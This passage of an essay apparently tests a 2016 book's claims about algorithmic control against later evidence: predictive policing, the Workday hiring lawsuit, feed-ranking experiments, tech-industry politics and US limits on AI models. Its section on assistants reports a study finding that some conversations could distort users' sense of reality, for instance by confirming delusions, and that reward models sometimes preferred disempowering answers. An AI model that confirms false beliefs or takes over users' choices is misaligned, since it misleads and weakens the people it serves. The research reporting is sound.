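| Type of crime | Predictions | Crimes reported | Crimes that matched a prediction | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | about 10,100 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |

The last column makes the software look somewhat worse than it was. The software issued so many predictions that its success rate would have been only 2.4% even if every robbery and assault had matched exactly one of them. A fairer measure is the share of crimes it anticipated, which was 14% of the robberies and assaults and 7% of the burglaries. Some "wrong" predictions may also have coincided with unreported crimes. But an officer following the robbery and assault forecasts would have had to visit about 180 boxes to be in the right place once, and The Markup rates the software as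 only slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

Plainfield officials said the police department had paid for Geolitica's software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. The loop in which patrols generate the records that justify more patrols therefore could not start there. Lists of Geolitica's customers overstate how far predictive policing has spread, because they would count Plainfield.

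Geolitica announced in 2023 that it would close, but a larger company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. The audit describes software from the time Vion-Dury was writing, and newer systems may predict better.

European law now restricts part of the practice, which partly answers Vion-Dury's call to resist "while it is still possible". Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether a particular person will commit a crime, if they rely solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban generally does not cover software like Geolitica's, which makes predictions about places, and it may allow systems that also use facts linked to a crime. The Act classes many other police uses as high-risk and sets conditions for them. Those conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025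 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

### Recruitment

Hiring software has spread much further. Hale (2026), citing Reuters in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reports that more than four in five American employers use AI to hire or screen people. Workday, a Californian company, provides recruitment software to many of the largest employers, and a lawsuit against it may decide who is responsible for the results.

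Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and got none of them. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that nobody had read the applications. They also allege that the software learns what a good applicant looks like from employers' existing staff, but Workday denies that its tools work that way. Rouvroy described this mechanism in 2016.

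Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She allowed the plaintiffs to argue "disparate impact", meaning that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. A court can therefore hold a company responsible for an outcome nobody planned, and on one reading, Vion-Dury's "political project" does not require a plan either.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants sue together for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. According to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday failed in the summer of 2026 to get claims under Californian law dismissed, and then to obtain an early appeal. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027,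 and no court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

Workday's defence matters for the book's argument as well as the case. The company told Fortune (2025) that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. In its latest filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it adds that each employer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features. In the plaintiffs' own declarations, 112 employers had enabled one and nearly 500 had not, and applicants reported the same rejections and silence from both groups. If Workday is right, many people who blame an algorithm were passed over without one. Rejection is also the usual outcome. The plaintiffs put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers, about thirteen applications per offer.

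As in Plainfield, a customer who has the software may not be using it. Workday also argues that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Applicants could hardly have such evidence, since they see only the rejection, so Workday's defence now relies partly on the secrecy that critics of profiling complain about.

### News feeds

Social networks choose what to show each user largely by predicting what that user will click on, watch or share. Field experiments can therefore test whether prediction changes what people think. Doctorow doubts that it does.

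In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, assigned at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other side did not change.

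Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, whom they chose to follow and kept following after it was switched off. This resembles La Boétie's account of custom, because an outside influence continued as the user's own habit. It also changes the meaning of large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed and found no effect on political attitudes. Many people read those results as evidence that algorithms don't affect attitudes. However, the X result rests on only about 1,200 participants who started on the chronological feed, a smaller group than the study's total suggests. They had also opted out of X's default, so they may differ from other users.

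In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tried to influence people for the better by changing their social media feeds. Around the 2024 presidential election, they gave 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds for six months. Five alternative algorithms promoted content such as posts likely to appeal to both parties or news from reliable outlets. Together, the algorithms reduced an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other narrowed by 1.5 points. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues had found that a shorter intervention on X alone narrowed the gap by 2.1 points.

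The gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the new feeds reversed roughly two and a half years of that growth. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and a platform that changed its feed for everyone might have a larger effect.

Feeds steer people, but weakly. Nobody could use an effect this small to control a particular person, but a platform that moves millions of people slightly in the same direction could still affect a close election. Gauthier and colleagues found that the effect persists, so the platform might not need to keep pushing. Doctorow's scepticism is therefore better supported for individuals than for electorates.

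### Everyday assistance

Of the book's claims about the spread of algorithms, the one that has held up best is in its summary, which describes people who let algorithms assist them, guide them and take charge of them. This must have sounded exaggerated in 2016, when digital assistants mostly set timers and answered simple questions. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by late 2025 more than 800 million people were using it every week.

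The effect on users is harder to measure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone really values, the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could lead to any of these. They used an AI model to rate the conversations and checked its ratings against human ratings.

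The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), was that the conversation could seriously distort the user's view of reality, for instance because the assistant confirmed a delusion. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use. Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. That is probably an underestimate, because people who regret taking advice seldom go back to tell the assistant.

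Some users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a partner, sent them, and later complained that "it wasn't me". Others asked whether they should shower or eat first. These cases are closer to what Vion-Dury described than anything in the feed experiments, and the users had sought the guidance themselves. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation.

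That preference gives companies a reason to build assistants that take over more than they should, even if nobody wants to control the users. Developers train assistants partly on what people approve of. Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave the more disempowering answer the higher score. They also found that disempowering conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though they could not say why.

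The study does not compare AI advice with human advice. People have always asked friends what to write to a lover, and friends give bad advice too. But hundreds of millions of people now ask the same few AI systems, so a fault in one can affect all its users at once. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic when they wrote it. A company secretly planning to make its customers dependent would be unlikely to publish the evidence, though a company that wants to look responsible might.

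### What Silicon Valley wants

The strongest evidence of a deliberate project concerns a few rich men. In *Apocalypse Nerds* (2025), the French journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet argue that "technofascists" have taken power and trace the reactionary currents behind them. The investor Peter Thiel and the writer Curtis Yarvin are among the figures in this world. Yarvin wants to replace democratic government with something like a chief executive. Thiel wrote in 2009, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He also invested early in Facebook and co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis to armies, police forces and, since 2016, France's domestic intelligence service.

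Elon Musk has turned money into political power more directly. He bought Twitter, now X, in 2022, spent more than $250 million to help Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections, and then led a government cost-cutting team that sought access to tax and social security records. One of the better tests of intention is whether a company gives up revenue to keep its influence, and Musk's ownership of X comes closest to meeting it. In July 2023 he said that X had lost about half its advertising revenue, and he later insulted the advertisers who had left. He may simply have misjudged them, but a wish for profit does not explain his conduct well.

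These men clearly have political aims, but it is less clear that they are the aims Vion-Dury described. Someone can want to replace democracy without wanting algorithms to guide people's daily choices, and the owner of a company whose algorithms do guide them can vote for the centre-left. Palantir is the best link between opposition to democracy and algorithmic guidance, although its customer in France is an elected government.

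These men don't represent the industry either. In 2016, Thiel stood out for supporting Trump, and about 73% of voters in Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley, chose Hillary Clinton. In 2024 about 68% chose Kamala Harris, while Trump's share had risen from about 21% to 28%. Most of these voters don't run technology companies, so a survey of people who do is more useful. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs for a 2019 study and found that they were liberal on social questions and favoured taxing the rich to help the poor, but were conservative about regulating business.

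This combination fits the reading of "political project" that needs no plan. The entrepreneurs shared a dislike of rules that would restrain prediction, but not a wish to control anyone. Even that agreement has weakened over AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI and had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safeguards. This spending is evidence that some companies act together in politics but that the industry as a whole does not.

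Feeds offer another test. If business incentives are the cause, companies should behave alike even when their owners disagree. Facebook, X and TikTok have very different owners, one of them Chinese, yet all three rank posts by predicted engagement, which makes it hard to call this shared direction Silicon Valley's project. Even the conservative tilt of X's feed may owe less to Musk than it seems, since an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content years before he bought the company.

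Competition may not entirely excuse the companies, though. The alternative feeds that Stray and colleagues tested reduced daily use per person by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. On this evidence, a platform seems able to offer a less divisive feed without losing much use, so declining to offer one is a choice. But small losses add up across billions of users, which may be enough to explain that choice without any political motive.

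### Pressure from the state

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft looked less like La Boétie's tyrant than like his courtiers, who had to guess what he wanted, when each gave $1 million to the fund for Trump's second inauguration. Many of their employees had supported Trump's opponent.

In 2026 the American government showed that it could restrict access to leading AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and had denied creating any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model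 Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

A government department can interrupt the companies' supposed plan within days, so they don't fully control it. This is a serious difficulty for the idea that they are carrying out a comprehensive political project of their own. The interpretation that doesn't require a plan holds up better, because businesses can keep steering their users in similar ways under government supervision.

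Supervising the companies does not make users freer. The government restricted which models Anthropic could offer but did not address how assistants guide their users. Officials who can decide which assistants reach the public also gain some influence over the advice people receive. Vion-Dury expected the industry to hold that power, but in June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access for nineteen days because of a decision that neither they nor the company had made.
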